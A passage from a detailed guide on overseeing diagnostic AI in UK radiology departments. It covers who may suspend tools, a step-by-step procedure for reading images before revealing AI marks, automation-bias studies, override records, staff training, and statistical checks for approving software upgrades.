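|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | People with competence, training and authority | Nobody in particular at the hospital | The hospital | The hospital, which must suspend a tool that presents a risk | A possible fine, depending on the country for public hospitals |
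| Australia and New Zealand | The radiologist | Radiologist information officer, if the employer grants the power | Radiologist information officer, if the employer grants the power | Radiologist information officer, if the employer grants the power | A departure from professional standards |
| United States | A physician trained to use the tool | The governance group | The governance group | Whoever the practice chooses | No ARCH-AI recognition; possible evidence in a negligence claim |
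| UK today | The reporter | Nobody in particular | The individual the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to designate | Whoever the department's own procedure names | A departure from professional guidance |

The test in Article 26 is the easiest thing to copy. Without any change in the law, a trust can write into the letter of appointment that the holder must have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee each tool. The wording also helps the holder, who can point to whichever of the four is missing.

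Trusts could also adopt the EU's duty to suspend as policy. Adding a duty to the power to suspend would protect a named clinician whose colleagues want to keep the tool running. The duty should apply only where there is reason to suspect a risk to patients, because a duty to suspend at every fault would soon lead departments to switch tools off for trivial reasons.

The UK can take the idea of a specialist post from the Australian and New Zealand standards but should not restrict it to radiologists. The American rule that only physicians may use the AI would be worse, since UK radiographers already sign reports and are accountable for them. Excluding them would leave some departments with no one to read the X-rays that the tool analyses.

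Two American practices would be easy to adopt in the UK. Members of a committee can recuse themselves when it considers a tool they requested. The software inventory that IR(ME)R already requires in Great Britain can include a column naming the clinician responsible for each tool.

Accreditation might encourage reluctant trusts to appoint a named clinician. One of the UK clinical scientists whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed suggested using it to ensure that each NHS trust had designated experts to oversee its AI. The Royal College of Radiologists and the College of Radiographers could add a requirement for a named clinician to their existing Quality Standard for Imaging without waiting for Parliament. Assessors should ask for evidence that the clinician has time for the role and has used its powers, such as a refused upgrade or a test of the switch-off procedure, because a trust can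 too easily just declare that it has appointed someone.

A trust can also promise not to penalise the holder for doing the job, as German law requires. UK employees already have some protection if they raise safety concerns as whistleblowers, but a radiologist who suspends a popular tool should not need to bring a tribunal claim to find out whether that protection applies.

Fines for failing to appoint a named clinician would need legislation, as would strict liability for software in Great Britain. Until the law changes, a patient harmed by a faulty tool in Northern Ireland may have a better claim against the manufacturer than a patient harmed by the same tool in Great Britain.

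## Deciding whether to accept or override a result

A reporter with the authority to override AI must still decide in each case whether to do so. Accepting a result means checking it and issuing a report that agrees with it, while overriding it means issuing a report that departs from it. Neither is a safe default, because a reporter who accepts a false alarm may send a healthy patient for a CT scan, and one who overrides a correct flag may send a patient with lung cancer home.

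The Royal College of Radiologists has published most of the advice a reporter needs, across several documents. This advice can be combined into a six-step procedure, and most steps should take seconds when the reporter's reading matches the software's result.

### The procedure for one examination

1. Confirm that the patient and the scan fall within the tool's intended purpose. The result must belong to this examination, and the manufacturer must cover the patient's age, the body part and the type of image. Routing rules should catch most mismatches earlier, but no such rule protected the children in the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance, whose head scans went to a worklist sorted by an adult-only tool. For a patient outside the purpose, a clean result carries no weight. A mark that the reporter has already seen deserves a look, because the shadow may be real, but nobody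 knows how often such marks are right. The reporter should also tell the named clinician, since the next patient like this one will probably take the same route.

2. Form a first reading without the AI. The reporter reads the clinical question, searches the whole image and reaches an answer definite enough to turn out wrong, such as "no nodule, small left effusion". Dictating it into the draft report leaves a timed trace. A mental note is quicker, but people revise mental notes without noticing.

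3. Reveal the AI result and compare it with the first reading, one finding at a time. On a single X-ray the two may agree about an effusion and differ about a nodule.

4. Resolve any difference. The reporter looks again at the disputed area, then at earlier scans, then at the clinical details. A nodule that has looked the same for five years is unlikely to be cancer, while a patient who is coughing up blood needs a lower threshold for a CT scan. If the doubt remains and the answer would change the patient's care, the reporter asks a colleague, who should see the image before hearing either opinion.

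5. Record the reason. A few words are enough for most cases.

6. Communicate the finding. An urgent one needs a phone call or the department's alert system. If another doctor may already have seen the AI's marks, the reporter should tell that doctor about the disagreement, or the doctor may go on treating a bleed that isn't there.

If the reporter is still unsure after step 4, they can report the doubt, for example as a possible nodule that needs a repeat X-ray in six weeks. This is recorded as accepting the flag, because the patient gets the follow-up that a true nodule would need.

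The second step needs adapting for tools that do more than mark an image. With a measurement tool, the reporter can judge by eye whether a nodule has grown before looking at the tool's volume measurement. With a drafting tool, the reporter should note the main findings before opening the draft, so that they have their own reading to compare it with, and then check the draft for omissions as well as errors.

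### Reading first when the AI has already finished

Two pieces of advice from the Royal College of Radiologists can seem, on a quick reading, to conflict over whether the human or the software should go first. In its 2024 deployment guidance, the College tells departments to train users to make their own interpretation before reviewing the AI findings. It suggests that the display software support this by requiring an extra click to show the AI result. In its 2026 consultation draft on workflows, the College sets a standard that AI analysis should be complete and available on the PACS "before a human reporter starts image interpretation".

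A reporter can follow both rules, because the standard concerns when the result arrives in the PACS and the training advice concerns when the reporter looks at it. For example, the software might finish its analysis at 10:02. At 10:30 the reporter opens the image with the marks hidden, dictates the findings, and then clicks to reveal the marks at 10:32.

It works only if the viewer can switch the marks on and off. The PACS can do this when the AI platform sends the marks as a separate layer, which DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows in several ways. It cannot do so when the platform burns the marks into a copy of the image, known as a secondary capture. A department that can only get burned-in copies can still set the PACS to leave them out of the opening layout, and reporters can view them last.

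The requirement to have the result ready is older than the College's 2024 advice to read first. The first edition of the College's workflow guidance, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), contains almost the same sentence, included to prevent radiologists from inadvertently reporting an image before the software has analysed it. The later draft therefore carried over an earlier standard that was compatible with the 2024 advice, and did not abandon that advice.

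The Royal College of Radiologists has, however, changed its position on burned-in marks. In 2021 it called secondary capture "not an acceptable image formatting option", because the viewer cannot turn the marks off. In its 2026 draft it calls the format "currently acceptable", although it prefers structured formats and has itself warned about the effect on trainees. The change may reflect what many hospital systems can display, but it allows the format that makes it hardest to read an image before seeing the AI's marks.

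The draft's main reason for letting users turn AI results on and off is to help trainees, whereas the 2024 advice covers every user. The 2024 advice is the better rule because, in experiments, consultants also follow wrong suggestions.

The Royal College of Radiologists published the final version of the second edition in October 2026, replacing the 2021 edition. A department that based its policy on the consultation draft should compare that draft with the final version, particularly on the ready-first standard and burned-in marks, because either may have changed after consultation.

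Even when the AI's marks are switched off, the worklist can reveal its result. If the list shows "lung nodule" beside the patient's name, the reporter knows the result before opening the image. The department can hide the label and show only the priority, but a reporter who knows how the list works will guess that a routine X-ray near the top has been flagged. Triage therefore partly conflicts with an uninfluenced first reading. For a suspected brain bleed, speed matters more. For a chest X-ray requested by a GP, the department could have one person manage the order of the list while reporters take the next case.

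The other problem is that if nobody may start reporting before the AI finishes, a software fault causes a backlog. The 2021 edition called for a way to send images straight to the PACS if the AI platform crashed or ran late. Departments should also set a time limit, very short for emergency scans, after which an examination joins the reporting queue without its AI result.

### Why a good reporter rejects most flags

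If 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays (2%) show a finding, a tool that detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 98 are false alarms, so a reporter with perfect judgement would reject 84% of the flags. A manager who saw only that rejection rate might wrongly conclude that the reporter was stubborn.

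The override rate also does not distinguish good reporters from bad ones. A careless reporter who dismissed 98 of the 116 flags at random would have the same rate, but would on average keep only about three of the 18 true findings and dismiss the other 15. Somebody has to check which of the rejected flags were right to tell the two apart.

A department also cannot compare override rates directly between lists, because the ideal rate depends on how common the finding is. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran on patients of whom 10% had the finding, it would produce 90 true flags and 90 false ones per 1,000 X-rays. The ideal override rate would drop from 84% to 50%, even with the same reporter. Once adjusted for this, disagreement rates can be used in monitoring.

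False alarms take time even when the reporter correctly dismisses every one. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says that AI for detection and triage can slow radiologists down because they have to follow up every mark and work out which are real. At half a minute each, the false alarms in the example take 49 minutes per 1,000 X-rays.

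Whether the extra 49 minutes are worthwhile depends on how good the department's reporters already are. If they would miss four of the 20 abnormal X-rays unaided, the tool must flag at least two of those four, because it misses only two of the 20, and it might flag all four. The benefit is two to four extra findings per 1,000 X-rays, provided the reporters accept the correct flags. That may well justify the time if the findings are early cancers.

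A tool produces more false alarms when it checks for several findings at once. If it checks for three, each with a specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent, about 27% of X-rays with none of the three will have at least one false mark. A department therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity for each abnormality, not just a single figure for the product.

The first reading also matters because the chance that a flag is right depends on how likely the finding seemed beforehand, which a reporter who sees the flag first never learns. A flag from this tool multiplies the odds of the finding by nine, because it flags 90% of X-rays with the finding and only 10% of those without it. On an average X-ray from this list, a flag raises the chance of the finding from 2% to about 16%, but on one where the reporter was already evenly divided, it raises the chance from 50% to 90%.

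By the same reasoning, the absence of a flag would lower a 50% chance to 10% if the reporter and the tool made their errors independently. But a faint nodule behind the heart is hard for both, so the real chance is probably higher than 10%, and even 10% may justify a CT scan. A clean AI result alone is not a good reason to drop a finding that the reporter can see.

### What readers do when the AI is wrong

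The calculation holds only if the reporter can tell true flags from false ones. Experiments on automation bias show how much the AI result can impair that judgement.

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

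A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. Each reader assessed every scan twice, once with AI annotations and once without. Some annotations marked normal variations in the arteries as aneurysms. The readers scored their level of suspicion, with the lowest score meaning an unremarkable scan.

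| Experience | Mammograms: correct rating, AI right | Mammograms: correct rating, AI wrong | Aneurysms: "unremarkable", no AI | Aneurysms: "unremarkable", false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, false results influenced inexperienced readers most. They did not affect very experienced readers of the brain scans on this measure, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

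Neither set of percentages predicts what happens in a hospital. The mammogram suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the main set were wrong. The main set also came straight after ten correct suggestions, which can build unearned trust in the software. Each aneurysm percentage is based on only 30 readings, so one or two inexperienced readers who trusted the software too readily could account for much of that group's fall from 19 unremarkable ratings to seven.

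Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited from AI assistance, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The accuracy of the AI did matter, because wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of assistance, which combines the gain from correct results with the harm from wrong ones. The other two experiments measured only the response to wrong results. An experienced radiologist may well resist false marks better than a less experienced one and still get no more overall benefit from the software. Seniority is therefore a poor reason for a department to exempt anyone from reading first,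 but there may be reason to give new reporters more supervised practice with wrong results.

Readers do not always trust software too much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. A radiologist or a commercial AI tool gave the first opinion, and a second reader made the final decision. The researchers randomised whether the second reader knew the source of the first opinion. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague.

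The AI-first arrangement nevertheless had lower crude accuracy. The AI correctly identified 79.5% of normal cases, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, so the second readers had more false alarms to overrule and did not overrule enough to make up the difference. After adjustment to the 0.6% cancer rate of a screening population, AI-first reading would recall 20.8% of women for further tests and human-first reading 16.8%. That is 40 more recalls per 1,000 women, for perhaps half an extra cancer detected. Both recall rates are far higher than in real UK screening, so the comparison is more useful than the individual figures. Readers who are properly sceptical of AI can still accept many of its false alarms if it produces enough of them.

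#### Reading order, explanations and time pressure

Interpreting an image before seeing the AI result also has a drawback. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI result, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They seem to have been defending their initial answer.

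This is the best argument against the 2024 advice, because a reporter who reads first and then dismisses every flag gains nothing from the software. Reporters should therefore take step 4 seriously and go back to the image before rejecting any flag. They should treat a correct flag on a nodule they missed as a sign that the software is working as intended. Animal X-rays differ from those of patients in a UK hospital, but there is no obvious reason why vets would be more attached to a first answer than doctors are.

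Explanations do not reliably help readers catch errors. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, AI advice on chest X-rays with an explanation that either outlined the suspicious area or compared the image with typical examples. When the advice was right, about 93% of diagnoses were correct with the outline and about 85% with the comparison. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter were correct with either explanation. A mark on the image makes a correct result easier to accept, but it also makes a false alarm more convincing by giving it a precise location.

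Time pressure may make the errors larger without making them more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 7% of cases they abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong AI advice. This was no more frequent under a time limit, but participants under time pressure appeared to move further towards the wrong answer. The 7% is much smaller than the effects in the mammogram experiment, possibly because these participants made their own estimates first, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

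*Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one AI developer. Participants mostly welcomed the tools and reported less work and more reliable diagnosis, but they also described over-reliance and less critical review of AI results. Because the interviews recorded perceptions, they cannot measure any loss of accuracy.

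### What a duty to "always check" can mean

NHS Resolution advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. The experiments support this advice but show that it is incomplete. The radiologists in the mammogram study could have checked every suggestion against the image in front of them, and many presumably thought they had.

Reporters can check an AI result more effectively if they have their own reading to compare it with. For a detection aid, the department should define a check as reading the whole image before revealing the AI result, then looking again wherever the two differ. This must apply to unflagged X-rays too. In the worked example, two of the 884 unflagged X-rays show the finding, and others will show something the tool does not look for. A reporter who only glances at the unflagged X-rays is accepting 884 results without checking them.

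The definition adds little work if reporters already read every image in full, because only the click and the comparison are new. If these add ten seconds to each examination, a department that reports 2,000 examinations a month needs between five and six more hours of reporting time each month. The named clinician should ask for those hours when the tool goes live. If the clinical director sets reporting targets that assume the AI makes reading faster, reporters will drop the first reading and stop following the written procedure.

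The department can go beyond this minimum for examinations where a wrong answer could lead to surgery or to a patient being sent home with a bleed, by asking for a second human opinion on any unresolved difference. For a low-risk measurement the reporter can check at a glance, such as the position of a feeding tube, it may be reasonable to show the AI result from the start.

Even a reporter who follows the procedure will let some wrong results through. The named clinician therefore should not approve a weak tool just because a radiologist looks at everything. Under test conditions, that safeguard failed more than half the time for the most experienced group of mammogram readers. The tool has to be good enough to be safe even when reporters are tired or persuaded by a wrong result.

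### What to write down

A useful record can be short, as the two entries below for an invented chest X-ray tool show. The first records an accepted flag and the second an overridden one.

> I accepted the AI result. AI v4.2 marked a nodule in the left mid zone that was not seen on the first reading. On review, I found a 9 mm nodule, partly behind a rib, that was absent on the X-ray of March 2024. I advised a chest CT, and the GP surgery was phoned at 14:20.

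> I overrode the AI result (v4.2), which marked a nodule in the right lower zone. No nodule was seen on the first reading. On review, the marked area is a nipple shadow, with a matching one on the left and the same appearance in June 2023. This finding needs no follow-up.

Each entry gives the AI result, the reporter's first reading, what the reporter did about the difference and what should happen next. The software should fill in the version number and the AI result, because a reporter who has to type them will eventually stop. The PACS or RIS could also log when the reporter saved the first reading and when the AI result appeared on screen, which would be better evidence of an independent reading than anything the reporter writes afterwards.

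The acceptance entry is the more uncomfortable of the two, because in it the reporter admits to having missed the nodule. Such cases also show whether the tool is worth having. If reporters write only "agree with AI", nobody can tell which nodules the software found and which the reporter had already seen.

#### Who should see the entry

Most override entries belong in a field linked to the examination, where the named clinician can search them, because a GP does not need to read about every false alarm. The report itself should mention the override if another doctor may have seen the AI's marks, or if the disagreement affects what the GP should do next.

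AI content that goes into the report needs a label. In the 2025 consultation draft of its reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists asked for reports to make clear which content is AI-generated and which comes from the author. A nodule volume copied from the tool would carry a note such as "AI measurement, checked". The College has since published the final standards, which replace those of 2018, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR publishes new imaging standards*, so departments should take their wording from that version. According to the summary of the College's *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations*, the standards apply to everyone who reports, whatever their profession, so they cover reporting radiographers as well as radiologists.

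#### Whether to document every disagreement

Every override is worth recording because nobody can know at the time which one will lead to a legal claim, and a missing explanation can count against the reporter or the trust. If reporters record only the cases they find interesting, the named clinician gets a distorted picture of how the tool performs.

The objection to requiring a typed reason for each override is that it takes time. In the worked example, the ideal reporter overrides 98 flags per 1,000 X-rays. If each reason takes 30 seconds to type, that would add 49 minutes to the 49 already spent assessing the false alarms. Reporters under that pressure will paste the same phrase each time. A record with "vessel" entered 98 times is worse than no record, because it suggests that the reporter checked each flag carefully when they may not have.

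A sensible compromise is to record every disagreement with one click and explain only a few in writing. The click records "AI mark rejected" or "AI missed finding", perhaps with a short menu of common causes. The reporter adds a sentence if a competent colleague might have agreed with the AI and an error would have serious consequences, if another doctor has seen the AI result, or if the reporter asked for a second opinion. If each click takes three seconds and one override in ten needs a sentence, this takes about ten minutes per 1,000 X-rays.

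Reporters are most likely to skip the "AI missed finding" click, because a missed finding leaves nothing on the screen to reject, whereas a false mark stays there until someone deals with it. In the example, only two findings are missed per 1,000 X-rays, so recording them takes very little effort. If reporters don't record them, the department may not learn of them until a patient is harmed.

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology in March about a pilot of one such tool, which aims to let radiologists reject a wrong AI finding from within the PACS. Sergey Morozov, who co-led the session, stressed that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected". In a UK department that would be the named clinician or someone working for them. If nobody reviews the rejections, reporting staff soon notice.

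Some people at the session worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against a radiologist. The worry is reasonable, because a trust cannot promise to keep the records from a court, and an override that turns out to be wrong will look bad however common such errors are. But a brief note written at the time usually helps a reporter who had a reason for disagreeing. The trust can also rule out the most likely misuse of the records, ranking reporters by how often they disagree with the software. The calculation above shows why that ranking would be meaningless.

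### Training the people who see the results

Most training in a new AI tool covers how to operate it, but reporters also need to know how often it will be wrong on their own patients. Manufacturers don't normally supply that figure because it depends on how common each finding is locally. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to estimate it in shadow mode by reviewing a sample of cases for each abnormality. A reporter who has been told to expect five false alarms for every true flag is less likely to lose patience with the tool in the first week.

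The same guidance suggests collecting teaching cases while the tool is in shadow mode. These include "wow" cases, in which the AI picks up an abnormality that is hard to spot, balanced with cases in which it overcalls or misses something. The balance is essential because a supplier's demonstration made up only of successes leads radiologists to trust the tool's later suggestions, as the first ten mammograms were meant to do in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

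A useful exercise would be to give reporters 20 flagged X-rays, of which only three are true positives, roughly the proportion in the worked example. They read each image before revealing the mark, then decide whether to accept it and write an entry. At the end they see which of the three they kept and how many false alarms they accepted. The session takes perhaps half an hour and lets reporters practise looking again as well as overriding.

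Some tools display a confidence score as a percentage beside each mark, and a reporter may take "90%" to mean a 90% chance of disease. The College warns that vendors mean different things by these figures and tells departments to ask what theirs refers to. In the worked example only 16% of flags are right, so the average flag is much less likely to be right than a score like 90% suggests. If the supplier cannot explain the score, the department should hide it.

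Anyone who can open the PACS may see the AI results, including doctors with no training in the tool. The College wants departments to train everyone with access, to consider limiting the results to trained staff, and to make clear that AI findings are provisional until a trained reporter has validated them. Limiting access is the more dependable measure in a hospital where junior doctors rotate every few months. If the PACS cannot restrict access, a "provisional, not yet reported" label on the marked image is a simple substitute. The department should also keep training records that cover agency staff, who may be reporting alone on their first night.

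Outside courses can teach the general principles. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists a September 2026 course on the fundamentals, including bias and the limits of models, and an October workshop on deployment. The British Institute of Radiology has launched an AI academy of live, interactive teaching for radiologists and other imaging staff, according to Imaging Technology News' *British Institute of Radiology Debuts AI Academy* (2026). Its first industry collaborators are DeepHealth and Harrison.ai, which both sell imaging AI. Vendors know their products well, but a department should not rely on them to teach reporters when to disagree with the software. That teaching needs examples of false alarms and misses from the department's own cases.

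## Approving a software upgrade

Reporters who have practised on a tool's false alarms and misses know how one version behaves with one set of scanners. Upgrading either the tool or a scanner can immediately make that knowledge out of date. The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance describes a case of each.

### A mammography update and a lung nodule update

According to the Royal College of Radiologists, a routine update to the mammography machines' software tripled a breast-screening AI's recall rate (the share of women it would call back for further tests) to nearly 50%, although the AI itself had not changed.

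The manufacturer's preset threshold for the AI was already wrong for these machines before they were updated. Researchers in Aberdeen ran the AI on 55,916 past examinations from an NHS screening service in Scotland, so its results affected nobody's care. At the preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women. More than four-fifths of the examinations came from before the update, so even if the AI had recalled every woman examined afterwards, it must have recalled over a third of those examined before.

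The tripling appeared only after the manufacturer had set a threshold for this site. The AI then recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month on the old machine software and 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The first human readers recalled 2.5% to 7.9% a month throughout, so their work would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found the cause by checking the software version recorded in the image files.

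The manufacturer solved it by setting a separate threshold for each version of the machine software (0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new, on a scale from 0 to 1). With these thresholds, the AI recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first reader. The College describes the recalibrated rate as in line with clinical expectations. That is generous, because UK screening services are expected to recall fewer than 9%, although the manufacturer intended the AI to work alongside human readers. Few departments could do this recalibration themselves. It used more than 16,000 examinations, plus 35 extra cancers because too few had been found since the update.

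In the lung nodule case, staff noticed that a tool for measuring nodules on chest CT gave different results after an update to the AI itself, and they compared scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The Royal College of Radiologists does not say how many scans were compared or which version was right, so these percentages are a reason for caution but not an estimate for other products.

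Upgrading a measurement tool carries an extra risk because doctors judge growth by comparing two scans. Suppose the old version measures a nodule at 200 mm³ in January, and the new version measures the unchanged nodule at 260 mm³ in July. That looks like 30% growth, and British Thoracic Society guidelines treat an increase of 25% or more as significant. The patient might have a biopsy because of the upgrade. The reverse error could hide a growing cancer. After an upgrade, reporters should therefore measure the earlier scan again with the new version before comparing the two.

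### Better overall, worse for some patients

A new version is usually an improvement. The best evidence of how an upgrade affects individual patients comes from Norway. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of one commercial mammography AI on 117,709 screening examinations. The AI scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

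| | Old version scored 10 | New version scored 10 | Moved up to 10 | Dropped below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 cancers found between screening rounds | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version was clearly better at picking out the cancers that screening had found, but it downgraded 11 of them, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Among the 200 women whose cancers emerged between screening rounds, 47 moved into or out of the top category, though the total in that category stayed about the same. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled but who didn't have cancer, up from 774.

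Larsen and colleagues studied one product on one make of machine, so other upgrades may behave differently. But a supplier could truthfully describe this upgrade as "improved accuracy", and a department that read only those words would not know it had lost anything.

### Four changes that need different checks

An upgrade to the AI is only one of the changes that can alter its results.

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong | Minimum check |
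|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | A new version of a nodule detector | It finds and misses different nodules | Run both versions on the same scans |
| The scanner or its image processing | An update to a mammography machine | The AI receives images that look different | Compare flag rates before and after, scanner by scanner |
| The threshold | A lower cut-off, to catch more cancers | False alarms rise and unflagged patients wait longer | Apply the new cut-off to last month's stored scores |
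| The hosting platform | New routing rules or message formats | Correct results arrive late, go missing or reach the wrong list | Send test examinations through the whole system |

When the scanner has changed, the department has to compare groups of patients examined before and after the update. Running two AI versions on the same scans would not show the effect of the scanner change, and patients are not X-rayed twice to compare software. If the AI normally flags 12 in every 100 examinations, a rise to 36 will be obvious within the first hundred after the update. A smaller shift takes longer to detect and may reflect a change in the mix of patients.

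Scanner updates are also the easiest to overlook. The engineer who installs one may not know that the department uses AI, and the AI's manufacturer may not know about the scanner. Medical physics staff usually know about both, so they should tell the named clinician before any update that could change how images look. The named clinician should decide whether the AI may go on analysing that scanner's images, but should not have a veto over the update itself, which may improve images or reduce the dose.

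Settings that suit one department may not suit its neighbour. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 machines, which is most of the machines in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that image-processing versions, settings and doses varied. The audit used data recorded in the image files and did not measure the effect on any AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows that such differences can affect an AI. When researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, its threshold needed recalibrating because the images or patients differed too much from the earlier data.

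### The approval procedure

The full procedure below is for a new version of the AI. Some steps take minutes.

1. Get notice and proper release notes. Thirty days is a reasonable minimum. The notes should state what changed, why, which patients and scanners the manufacturer tested it on, what the results were and which faults remain. "Performance improvements" is not enough. If the supplier cannot say whether an update may alter results, the department should assume that it may.

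2. Check the regulatory status. The UKCA or CE mark must cover the new version, and the named clinician should compare its intended purpose with the old one line by line. If the upgrade adds a new finding or a new group of patients, the department is really adopting a new tool and should repeat the checks it made before first going live.

3. Revise the hazard log. In England, DCB0160 applies to updates as well as to the first installation. The manufacturer updates its own safety documents under DCB0129, and the clinical safety officer then adds any local hazard, such as reporters comparing measurements from different versions. According to IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024), software that is not a medical device will probably still count as health IT under both standards. A drafting tool that escapes device law therefore still needs this step.

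4. Run both versions in parallel. The old version stays in clinical use while the new one analyses the same scans in shadow mode.

5. Check the threshold. A score of 0.4 from the new version may not mean what it meant before, so the department should count how many examinations the new version flags at the current setting and decide whether reporters can cope with that number.

6. Retrain the staff who see the results. A one-page note with a few example images may be enough for a small change. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* recommends that training records cover equipment functions that differ significantly from what staff are used to.

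7. Prepare a rollback plan. It names who can restore the old version, how long that takes and who will look again at examinations read in the meantime. Somebody should test it before the upgrade. If the supplier cannot restore the old version, the plan is to switch the tool off.

8. Approve or refuse in writing. The named clinician records the version, threshold, scanners covered, evidence and reasons.

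9. Update the software inventory on the day the new version goes into use.

The named clinician should have the department choose the test scans and judge the results, though the supplier can run the software. The same government guidance recommends that staff authorised by the employer test equipment before clinical use, and that the installing company's service engineers not do it alone.

A security patch that does not change the AI or its threshold does not need a parallel run. Running a handful of test examinations to confirm that the results are identical to the old ones should be enough.

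If five tools each have three upgrades a year, and each upgrade takes eight hours, the work comes to 120 hours a year, or ten hours a month on top of routine monitoring. Trusts with the same tool could share the work, and the Royal College of Radiologists' AI registry can help them find each other. Each trust would still need its own threshold check, because its scanners may differ.

### Working through a parallel run

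Suppose a department runs 500 recent chest X-rays through the old and new versions of a nodule detector. They disagree on 40.

| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Old version does not flag | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

The flag rate has risen from 14% to 18%. McNemar's test, which compares two results for the same patients, shows whether chance could explain the rise. It ignores the 460 X-rays on which the versions agree. If neither version were more likely to flag than the other, each disagreement would be like the toss of a coin, and the 40 would split roughly 20 to 20. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two groups divided by their total:

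(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

If both versions flagged X-rays at the same rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand runs. The new version almost certainly flags more X-rays, and the true rise is probably between 1.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test cannot show whether the extra flags are correct. It can also miss a major change. If the 40 disagreements had split 20 to 20, the statistic would have been zero, even though 40 patients would have received a different result. The Norwegian cancers found between screening rounds split almost as evenly, at 23 to 24.

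An experienced reporter therefore has to review all 40 X-rays, ideally without knowing which version flagged which, and with later scans to settle doubtful cases. At three minutes each this takes two hours. Suppose the review gives these results:

| | Real nodule | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| No longer flagged | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Net change with the new version | +4 | +16 | +20 |

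The new version finds six nodules that the old one missed, and misses two that the old one found. If both versions were equally good at finding nodules, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The department has good evidence that the new version raises more flags, but only weak evidence that it finds more nodules.

A department that reports 2,000 chest X-rays a month can expect about 64 more false alarms a month, which would take about half an hour to dismiss at 30 seconds each. Most named clinicians would accept that for a probable gain of 16 nodules, but they should first look closely at the two lost nodules. If both lay behind the heart, reporters need to know. If one was large and obvious, the clinician should ask the manufacturer for an explanation before approving the upgrade.

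Reviewing only the X-rays on which the two versions disagree is enough to compare them. It does not measure the accuracy of either version, because both may have missed the same nodule among the 400 X-rays that neither flagged.

A measurement tool needs a different comparison, because its results are numbers. The department should count the patients whose follow-up would change. If the true rate were 20%, as in the lung nodule case, a run of 50 scans would include about ten such patients, and almost always at least one.

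### How many known positives to test

Five hundred consecutive X-rays are a poor test of whether a new version misses disease, because so few of them show any. If 2% show a nodule, the run contains only ten, and a version that misses one nodule in four would still flag all ten in about one run in 18.

If something has not happened in n cases, the "rule of three" puts its true rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance of passing a test by luck, since a version with a miss rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of flagging all n nodules. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

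| Known positives, all flagged | Miss rate is probably below | Consecutive X-rays needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 60 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |

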